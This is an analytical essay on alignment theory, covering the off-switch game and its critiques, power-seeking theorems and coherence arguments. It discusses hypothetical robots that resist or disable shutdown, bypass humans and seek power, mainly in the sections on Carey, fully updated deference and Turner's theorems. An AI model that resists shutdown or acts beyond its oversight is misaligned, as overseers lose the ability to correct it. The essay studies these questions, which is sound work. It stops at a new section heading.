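The left side is the average result of learning first and then choosing the best action, and the right side is the result of choosing now. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision to allow the action or press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to this theorem.

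The analogy gives an outside reader a list of conditions to check. The agent must maximise expected utility, getting the information must not itself lower the agent's utility, and the agent must be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly.

The worked example also shows that receiving information differs from deferring. If the human errs half the time, her answer is useless. A robot that hears it but stays free to ignore it can still act and expect 2, while a robot that has handed her the decision expects only 1. Listening, the subject of Good's theorem, coincides with obeying, the subject of the off-switch result, when the human is always right. Neth likewise points out that valuing information and deferring can diverge when signals mislead.

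### Errors in the human and errors in the robot

The 2016 formula for an imperfect human applies only if the robot's belief follows a normal distribution. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues removed this condition in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They treat the human as a rational player with a random utility function, who maximises U with some probability and −U otherwise. Maximising −U can represent any mistake here because, with only two options, a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

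The robot then needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

P(good) × P(right | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(wrong | bad) × average loss

With the earlier numbers, this again gives 6 − 10p. It also covers a human who makes one kind of error more often than the other. If she never approves a bad action but rejects half the good ones, the robot should still wait, because waiting yields 3 and acting yields 2. Acting is better than waiting if the expected benefit she would block exceeds the expected harm she would prevent.

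This paper has misprints too. The main theorem, as stated, uses the chance that the human is right about a bad action where it should use the chance that she is wrong, as the proof does. With the printed formula, waiting for a perfect human in the worked example would yield 2 instead of 6, so the robot would gain nothing from her. The printed rule for when to act omits a term that first appears in the third line of the proof. The two remaining terms are each zero or negative, and under the rule the robot acts when their sum is positive, which never happens. Anyone who puts numbers into these formulas can find the mistakes, which is an advantage of stating a claim as a formula, but five authors published them without correcting them.

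Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, moved the mistake from the human to the robot. In his example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed the wrong sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead and values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

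The faulty robot still treats the human's instructions as evidence about θ. But it prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so the evidence can't change its choice. In 5 per cent of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can yield more than 2, the human expects to lose overall whatever instructions she gives. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring an order to shut down.

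Carey then tried several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works, the expected loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but not if doing so leaves it slightly better off. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work despite serious errors elsewhere.

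Hadfield-Menell has since responded to Carey's paper in a public exchange that was mostly about how the forum LessWrong received CIRL. He said the paper was a long and complicated way to introduce a new set of assumptions, and he didn't think it would or should pass peer review. In his view, CIRL was a language for describing alignment problems precisely and had never been presented as a solution to them. He also argued that theorists make progress by studying useful simplifications they know to be false.

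The reply is right about the logic. Carey doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem, and he says it holds if the robot's prior and reward function are "completely free of errors". Anyone can avoid a theorem's conclusion by denying one of its premises. Carey also chose the numbers, so his example shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it would happen.

People need an off switch mainly when something has gone wrong, and a badly specified goal is one of the more likely things to go wrong. The assumption that Carey dropped is therefore least safe when people most need the switch. The 2016 paper lists model misspecification as future work. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which Hadfield-Menell and Russell co-authored, proposes that a robot obey for a trial period and keep obeying if its model predicts the human's orders badly. Carey showed that a robot can pass this test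 if it mistakes one action for another, because it then seems to predict every order perfectly.

Hadfield-Menell's defence of CIRL as a language is stronger, because Carey stated his objection in a variant of the same formalism and thought it "quite feasible" to describe a system with a reliable shutdown module in it.

### A robot with other ways to learn

The objection that alignment researchers have discussed most is that a robot has no reason to keep deferring to humans once it has learned everything it can about their preferences. *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the full argument on Arbital, a website where MIRI researchers explained their ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the page as MIRI's response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley.

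This objection doesn't apply to the original game, because a robot that waits for a perfect human already gets max(U, 0) every time, and more knowledge could not improve on that. In Arbital's example, the robot has more options. It has three candidate goals, one of which is the human's true goal. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and concludes that the true goal is one of the other two. It could then pursue a compromise between them, or shut down and leave the humans to pursue their goal without it.

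Suppose that achieving the true goal perfectly is worth 100, that the humans would manage 60 by themselves and that the compromise is worth 50. If the robot can only choose between the compromise and shutting down, it shuts down. But if it can also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right and then pursue that goal, it can get a value close to 100. This is better than 60, so a robot that foresees it will learn the right goal resists shutdown even before it has learned anything.

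The robot defers to people only because it believes that their behaviour depends on the true goal. If their behaviour does depend on the goal, the robot can learn about the goal by watching them. One possible fix is to make the robot believe that it cannot learn the goal this way, but that would also remove its reason to defer.

Resistance would do little harm if the robot were sure to end up with the right goal, but that goal may not be among its candidates. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. People can correct it about the colour, but nothing they do will count as evidence against paperclips. Carey found the same weakness, caused by a wrong sign rather than a missing hypothesis. Arbital claims that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for a starting set of beliefs that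 would reliably lead to human values had quickly failed.

Part of the objection was already in the 2016 paper. Its conclusion warns that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital adds an argument that uncertainty alone can't fix this. The argument requires little more than expected utility, but Arbital uses terms such as "meta-utility function", and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten says he struggled with the page for "a really long time".

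Six years after his first paper, Carey returned to the subject in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), written with Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the five-number analysis. *Human Control* gives conditions under which a CIRL robot will shut down when the human would want it to. One is that the robot already knows the human's values from what it has observed. This fits Arbital's argument, since a robot that has learned the right values does no harm by trusting its own judgement. Carey and Everitt also find that CIRL can often fail a stricter test of whether people can still control the robot by giving it instructions.

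### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the versions of the game described so far, the human knows the value of the robot's action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues at CHAI, including Russell, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs. The robot knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

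| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human has to decide without knowing which code the robot has. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The overall average under this policy is 1. The pair do better if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The four possible payoffs are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. So the best policy has the robot bypass a perfectly rational human half the time.

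This does not harm the human in the model, because she and the robot share the same payoffs. It would be more worrying in a robot with a faulty goal, because people who saw it act without asking could not tell whether it was using private knowledge or making a mistake.

The original result still holds as a special case. If the robot's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, at least one optimal policy has the robot always defer. If the human's observations add nothing to what the robot already knows, at least one optimal policy has the robot never defer. Both results hold even if neither the human nor the robot knows everything.

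Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. A second example has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit, the best policy is for the robot always to ask, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full version number, the best policy is for the robot to run one type of code without asking, which yields an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always asked. Letting the robot send messages can also make it defer less. If it can report everything it has seen, always deferring is again a best policy. But if it has only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change the best policy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

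But more information never lowers the payoff that the pair can achieve together. This result follows directly from a 2010 theorem by the game theorists Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which is roughly a version of Good's theorem for two cooperating players. Garber and colleagues could use the theorem because they had stated the problem as a standard game of incomplete information.

They also credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original result holds only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. In the worked example, if asking a perfect human reduces the payoff by c, waiting yields 6 − c and beats acting only when c is below 4. For the robot that is 99 per cent sure, c must be below 0.1.

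### Other theories of choice

Two 2025 papers questioned the game's assumptions about rational choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a type of game from economics in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The human's message is a list of preferences between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility function from the list using a standard machine-learning method, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to the old one or ask her.

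With a single utility function, this confirms the earlier results that a robot never disables its switch if the human is perfectly rational, and that if she isn't, the robot has a reason to keep the switch working only if it is uncertain. Once sending messages reduces utility, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Three robots that represented their uncertainty in different ways made fairly similar decisions, so a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

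The results weaken when the human has several values that do not reduce to a single scale, as when a new recipe tastes better but is less healthy. The robot can then reject an option only if another is better by the standard of dominance it uses. If the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is never rejected, but it is no longer always the best option. Acting may not be rejected either, and the theory then gives the robot no reason to choose one over the other.

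Benavoli and colleagues also criticise the five-number analysis. They find it counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimises utility, and they object that the robot in that model never learns the human's preferences. The second objection is stronger, because the first concerns a bookkeeping device that works for any two options. They also misdescribe one of the five numbers, the probability that the action is good, as the probability that the robot is uncertain, which shows that trained readers can misread a paper even when it uses an established formalism.

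Neth, in *Philosophical Studies*, gives several reasons why an AI system might not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because the information might mislead it. The same can happen to an agent that has a range of probabilities for an event instead of one exact number. A referee suggested that developers could avoid building such agents. Neth accepts that this is reasonable, but answers that many people are sensitive to these kinds of risk and may want AI systems to respect that.

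His third reason applies even to ordinary expected utility. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Correct updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system might malfunction. According to Neth, if there is any chance of an updating error, however small, then in some situation the agent should refuse free information. This proves that exceptions exist, but it doesn't show that switching off a robot will often be one of them.

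Neth also considers a robot, Rob, that might mishear the answer of its user, Alice. Rob thinks a hotel booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Rob always hears correctly. If Rob confuses yes and no with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking without asking is already better at an error rate of 1.3 per cent.

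This second criticism is less new than the first, because Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had already analysed what happens when Alice gives the wrong answer, and the arithmetic is the same when Rob mishears the right one. Neth's more original contribution is to show how much the result depends on Good's conditions. Showing this required knowledge of a philosophical literature that few alignment researchers follow.

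### Who the critics were and what they changed

The original preprint appeared in November 2016. The main criticisms and extensions arrived as follows.

| Work | Assumption changed | Delay | Relation to the original group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wängberg and colleagues | Robot's belief follows a normal distribution | 7 months | Other AI safety researchers; the paper grew out of a workshop in a series linked to MIRI |
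| Carey | Robot's goal is correctly specified | 10 months | Alignment researcher funded by MIRI |
| Arbital | Robot can learn only from the switch | Undated, apparently about a year or less | MIRI |
| Garber and colleagues | Human knows all that the robot knows | 8 years | Same group, with Russell as a co-author |
| Benavoli and colleagues | Messages are free; values fit on one scale | Over 8 years | Outsiders, from computer science and statistics |
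| Neth | Robot values information and hears correctly | Over 8 years | Outsider, from philosophy, who presented the work at a CHAI workshop |

The early criticism came from people who already worked on AI safety. The two outside papers took more than eight years to appear, even though the game used familiar mathematics from the start. Shared definitions evidently did little to attract outsiders early on, but they let Neth raise points from his own field without first learning terms used only in AI safety.

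None of these critics refuted the theorem about a perfectly rational human, and Benavoli and colleagues proved a version of it by another route. But the critics did narrow what anyone can conclude from it. Russell had a broader conclusion in mind. According to Neth, Russell's 2019 book treats the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". In 2024, Russell co-authored a paper whose abstract says that AI agents assisting perfectly rational humans sometimes avoid shutdown.

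## Asking what a theorem shows: philosophers on power-seeking and coherence

Critics of the off-switch game changed its assumptions and worked out what followed. Critics of two other claims in alignment theory, mostly philosophers, accepted the theorems and asked what they showed about AI systems that anyone might build. The first claim is that most goals give a capable agent a reason to seek power. The second is that an agent must maximise expected utility or leave itself open to exploitation.

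### Four rankings out of six

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to outcome A, and right leads to a choice between B and C. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can list the six possible rankings of the three outcomes. Left is best in the two rankings that put A first, and right is best in the other four. Right is best more often because it leaves more outcomes available, even if the agent doesn't value choice for its own sake.

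In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved general versions of this result for MDPs. They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent machines to seek power and sceptics who thought this fear came from treating machines like people.

The proof relies on swapping labels. Swapping A with B in a ranking that makes left best, such as A, B, C, gives B, A, C, which makes right best. Every ranking that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many rankings favour right as left. The two rankings with C at the top also favour right, which gives right the majority. In a larger environment, the argument works if the part the agent can reach by going right contains a relabelled copy of the part it can reach by going left.

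"Most" here refers to the set of reward functions made by shuffling one function's rewards among the states. An action "tends to be optimal" if it is optimal under at least as many of these shuffles as the alternative is. The theorem is very general because it holds for every starting reward function, but it counts all shuffles equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, the best that any agent could follow, in a finite MDP where the agent always knows which state it is in.

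Their result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only where it ends up matters, not the reward it collects on the way. Shutdown is a state it can never leave. Suppose the agent could settle in any of four states with different rewards, one of which is shutdown. Shutdown is then best in only a quarter of the shuffles. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent that stays alive has thousands of places to end up. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggest in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

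Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. E averages over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and one that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3.

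This definition of power does not guarantee that seeking power is optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3. The route with more power is a detour, and it is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But it also says that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The philosophers' objections concern whether the theorem supports these last two statements.

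### From a useful means to a likely action

In 2012, before the theorem was proved, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally that certain means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Alignment researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects the inference that an agent will probably pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop advanced technology.

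For the sake of argument, Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, will have desires and that we should treat them as randomly chosen. He asks whether Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular act from n options. He finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

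The bias towards more choices agrees with the small case, where right has a chance of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Gallow found this bias using decision theory instead of MDPs, so his work supports the mathematics but limits its use. Having more choices later differs from having power over people, although some decisions may lead to both. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

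Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks what the theorems would have to establish to support that view. His answer is a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it and fewer still would try to take over the world. Thorstad raises five challenges:

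- *Premise shifting.* Many theorems establish something else, such as that agents keep their options open or avoid shutdown.
- *The wise fool problem.* The agents are supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity, but the models represent them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which leave out much of human reasoning.
- *Designer neutrality.* The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, although those people will use some judgement.
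- *Threat durability.* Some of the threats have simple technical fixes.
- *Amorality.* The agents have little moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

Thorstad does not claim to have shown that AI systems will be safe. He accepts that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but replies that this claim needs an argument, which the theorems do not provide. His point about moral understanding is weaker than his point about premises, because an agent can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. He recognises this gap and again asks for an argument that covers motivation.

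### Counting states in Dreamland

Thorstad returned to the subject in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which focuses on Turner's model. Its most original argument concerns the counting behind the theorem. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move through freely but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

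The small case shows why. If going left lets the agent choose among five versions of A that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts, there are seven outcomes, five of them on the left. Going right then leads to the best outcome in only two sevenths of the rankings, down from two thirds, even though nothing outside the agent has changed.

A defender can accept this result, in which case Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. Or the defender can answer that a sophisticated agent would recognize that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this answer. But it depends on what the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to apply without assumptions about that. An agent that cares only about the outside world would treat all of Dreamland as one outcome, and it might still resist entering. Predicting whether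 it would resist requires an account of which goals AI systems are likely to have.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a particular agent by shuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but hardly affects the chance that he commits a crime. An AI system's training likewise makes some goals much more likely than others.

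This is a good objection to reading the count as a probability, but it does not show that training will produce good goals. As an illustration, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, but an answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. Thorstad accepts that some faulty goals will escape detection, but doubts they will be faulty enough to cause disaster.

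Thorstad's account of the mathematics contains a slip. He reports that in one of Turner's environments, most reward functions favour entering the left-hand room over shutting down, whatever the discount rate. To settle in that room, the agent has to pass through an entrance, and there is only one state inside where it can stay. If one state has a reward of −1 and all the others 0, the better move depends on where the −1 is. Going left is better if it is on shutdown. Shutdown is better if it is on the entrance or on the state where the agent can settle. The two moves tie if it is anywhere else. Shutdown is therefore better for two placements of the −1, and going left for only one. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem because their shutdown result concerns agents that maximise average reward, which passing once through the entrance does not change. The slip does not affect Thorstad's objections.

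### What survives of the power-seeking claim

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees with Gallow and Thorstad that nobody had yet formalised the general claim satisfactorily. The existing theorems make specific assumptions about the environment and apply to agents that add up rewards over time. But he thinks the claim contains some truth, and he tries to state it for any finite sequence of choices and any ranking of final outcomes.

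Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions of power. He also proves that no such definition can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, we cannot tell which option offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals, so instrumental convergence does not help us predict what the agent will do. Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. For example, if going right in the small case let the agent choose among A, B and C, then going right would be at least as good as going left under all six rankings.

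Tarsney explains why a default tendency to seek power could matter even though designers do not choose goals at random. If most goals favour seeking power, and developers cannot reliably check an agent's goals before deploying it, they should not be extremely confident that training has removed the tendency. The theorem is then one premise of a longer argument, and Tarsney is unsure how much weight that argument deserves, because aligning AI agents may not be very hard.

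The best mathematical defence is Turner and Tadepalli's sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. According to the paper, the result holds even for agents that are not approximately optimal, as long as their decision procedure is *retargetable*, which means roughly that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect it from one outcome to another. For example, a clumsy agent might end up with its favourite outcome half the time, its second choice a third of the time and its least favourite a sixth of the time. In the small case, this agent goes right with probability 1/2 if A is its favourite, 2/3 if A is its second choice and 5/6 if A is its least favourite, so it is never more likely to go left than right.

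The sequel answers the complaint that real agents are not optimal, but it still counts shuffles equally. Thorstad's objection to that remains.

Turner himself now regrets the emphasis on optimal policies. In an online exchange, another alignment researcher had told him that thinking about them was misguided. The optimal policy for a human, for instance, would probably involve being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner compared his theory to the spherical cow of the physics joke, a simplification that one can gradually make more realistic. The other researcher replied that some simplified models leave people understanding less than before.

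Turner later wrote that his critic had been "very right" and that ignoring the point was "a serious error" that had made his work much less influential. He still thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that plan with goals of their own. He has also said that the 2021 paper strongly, and mistakenly, assumes that a trained agent wants reward. Developers use reward to adjust an agent's behaviour during training, and the resulting agent may want something else. He remains proud of the paper and thinks it was well written within its scope.

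This criticism came from inside the field and required knowledge of how training works. For their main points, the philosophers needed to be careful with words such as "most", "power" and "pursue", which they could do without having trained a neural network.

### The theorems behind "coherence"

Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, and he admits that this is a substantial assumption. Alignment researchers have often defended it with a *coherence argument*:

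1. There are theorems which imply that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, another to swap strawberry for chocolate and a third to swap chocolate for vanilla. It ends up with the ice cream it started with and three cents less. A trader could repeat this until the agent has no money left, so philosophers call it a *money pump*.

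Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up the theorems that alignment researchers had cited and found that none supports the first premise.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern; Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
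| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

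The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has four axioms. *Completeness* requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences like those in the ice cream example. *Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not reverse the agent's preference between them. *Continuity* requires that an agent that prefers one option to another still prefers it when it carries a small enough chance of a worse outcome. An agent that breaks any of the axioms does not maximise expected utility, but whether it will lose money is a separate question.

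Money-pump arguments are meant to answer that question. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave one for each axiom. Thornley points out that these arguments rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and that Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three axioms. If his argument for completeness fails, the other three rest on an unsupported premise.

### Trading A for B and B for A−

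Suppose an agent prefers a Fabergé egg with a dollar bill (A) to the same egg without the dollar (A−), but has no preference between a long-lost wedding album (B) and either version of the egg. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A−, but A must have a higher utility than A−.

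The agent starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent may accept because it does not prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and again the agent may accept. It now has A−, which is A minus a dollar, when it could have kept A.

But the agent's preferences did not force it to make both trades. Thornley proposes a rule under which the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent trades A for B, it turns down A. Since A− is worse than A, an agent following the rule refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A− to B. An agent that follows this rule avoids every money pump for completeness and still does not maximise expected utility.

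Thornley proves that an agent can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent that fails the last two conditions may lose money, but we can then blame its ignorance or poor reasoning instead of its preferences.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule, which is to trade only for something you strictly prefer. This blocks the pump above, but it fails if the trader offers to swap the agent's A for B and then B for something better than A. The agent refuses the first trade because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it misses the improvement.

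Gustafsson would object to Thornley's rule because it looks backwards. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so once the agent has the album, the egg it gave up should make no difference. Thornley replies that the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced agents will do, whereas Gustafsson's principle is about what rationality requires. An agent that can protect itself by remembering what it turned down has a good reason to do so, even if a philosopher would call this irrational.

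### The replies

The first critics to comment on Thornley's post objected to its title. One wrote that coherence theorems obviously exist, since the cited theorems are real and concern agents that are coherent in some sense. This commenter compared the post to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions do not always hold. Thornley replied that people could use the phrase "coherence theorems" however they liked, but that no theorem implied the first premise. This reply settles the logical point, though a less provocative title might have prevented some of the argument.

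The same commenter denied that most of the people Thornley quoted believed every advanced AI must maximise expected utility. Thornley said he was attacking a weaker claim, that any agent which does not maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The agent with the album is a counterexample to that claim.

A more interesting reply is that decision theory describes only an agent's behaviour, not how it stores its preferences. An agent that trades A for B and then refuses to trade B for A− behaves just like one that values B at least as much as A and more than A−. But if the same agent starts with B and has never been offered A, it may trade B for A−. No fixed ranking of the three options fits both cases, so an observer can distinguish this agent from one that has such a ranking.

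Someone could restore the fit between the theory and the agent by making the agent's past choices part of each outcome, but the theory would then predict very little. If the agent with the ice cream cares about sequences of trades instead of flavours, even trading in circles may be what it wants. Thornley therefore insists that we have to specify what the preferences are about before a coherence argument can predict anything.

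In one version of the reply, an agent that lives long enough will have turned down so many options that its rule settles most of its later choices. It may then look as if it had complete preferences all along. Thornley called this a great point and said he was still working out his view. Another commenter observed that the rule uses up memory and wondered whether it would still protect an agent surrounded by hostile agents.

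*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) stated the underlying claim more precisely and proved that it was false in general. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) then presented a positive result for a simple case. It considers an MDP without chance events and how an agent values the state of the world at some final time. This restricted theorem is compatible with Thornley's argument, which concerns the general claim.

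So Thornley has mostly won the logical dispute, but the prediction about AI remains open. Advanced systems might have complete preferences for reasons unrelated to money pumps, such as developers training them to put a number on every outcome. They might instead have incomplete preferences, copied from the people whose behaviour they learned from. In 2024 Thornley proposed deliberately giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that people could shut them down.

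### How long it took

Finding the gap in the coherence argument required no new mathematics. As Thornley wrote, "we only have to look up what cited ‘coherence theorems’ actually say". Yet philosophers made their criticisms long after the claims first appeared.

| Claim | Early statement | Criticism by philosophers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do not maximise expected utility are exploitable | Steve Omohundro, 2007 | Thornley, February 2023 | About 15 years |
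| Agents will probably pursue what is useful for most goals | Bostrom, 2012 | Thorstad, in a 2023 blog post; Gallow, 2024 | 11 years |
| Optimal policies tend to seek power | Turner and colleagues, preprint of December 2019 | Thorstad, November 2024 | 5 years |

Of the three claims, the one with a precise theorem had the shortest wait for criticism. This fits the argument for stating claims in shared mathematics, but three cases are very few, and the wait may have been shorter because far more people were thinking about AI by 2023 than in 2007 or 2012.

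The coherence case also shows that citing a famous theorem does not make an argument easy to check. Thornley quotes more than a dozen papers and posts, and several of them refer to a family of theorems without saying which one supports the claim. A reader who looked up one theorem and found a gap could always suppose that another theorem filled it. Omohundro did offer a derivation, but Thornley found that it overlooked completeness and continuity.

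Alignment researchers had meanwhile debated what the theorems meant for real AI systems. Rohin Shah, a co-author of Turner's paper, denied that coherence arguments imply that AI will be goal-directed. Grace (2021) argued against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. According to Thornley, both repeated the premise that agents who do not maximise expected utility choose dominated strategies, although Grace added that the relevant situations might never arise. Nobody had shown that the theorems supported this premise.

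Thornley was trained outside the field, but an organisation within it paid for his criticism: he wrote his post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. When he asked another philosopher, Adam Bales, for comments, Bales replied with his own draft on coherence arguments, which *Philosophical Studies* later accepted as *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. The argument was some fifteen years old by the time the two philosophers were both examining it, which suggests that it had mainly lacked attention from people with their training.

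## Reusing a result: causal influence diagrams as a common language

A shared formalism should save researchers work as well as attract critics. If two groups state their problems in the same terms, each can use the other's theorems, and readers can compare their proposals piece by piece. Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) are a good test of whether it does. A group of researchers, most of them at DeepMind, took a notation from decision analysis, proved new theorems about it and redrew other people's safety proposals in it.

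### How the diagrams work

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with chance nodes for events the decision-maker doesn't choose, decision nodes for its choices and utility nodes for what it tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance or utility node means the node it starts from affects the node it points to. An arrow into a decision node means the decision-maker knows the value of the node it starts from when it chooses. The graph contains no numbers. To turn it into a full decision problem, a modeller adds the probability of each event, given the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

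Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and he and James Matheson described influence diagrams in 1984 as an aid to human decision-makers. Judea Pearl's causal graphs show what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter connected the two kinds of graph in the 1990s. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the combination to predict what a machine will do if it has learned to maximise some objective.

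For this purpose, the arrows have to show real causes. Suppose a robot flips a switch, the switch turns on a heater and the heater warms the room. If the heater is on exactly when the switch is on, a diagram with separate arrows from the switch to the heater and from the switch to the temperature predicts the same events as the correct diagram. But it wrongly implies that the robot has no use for the heater.

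### A recommender and its users' opinions

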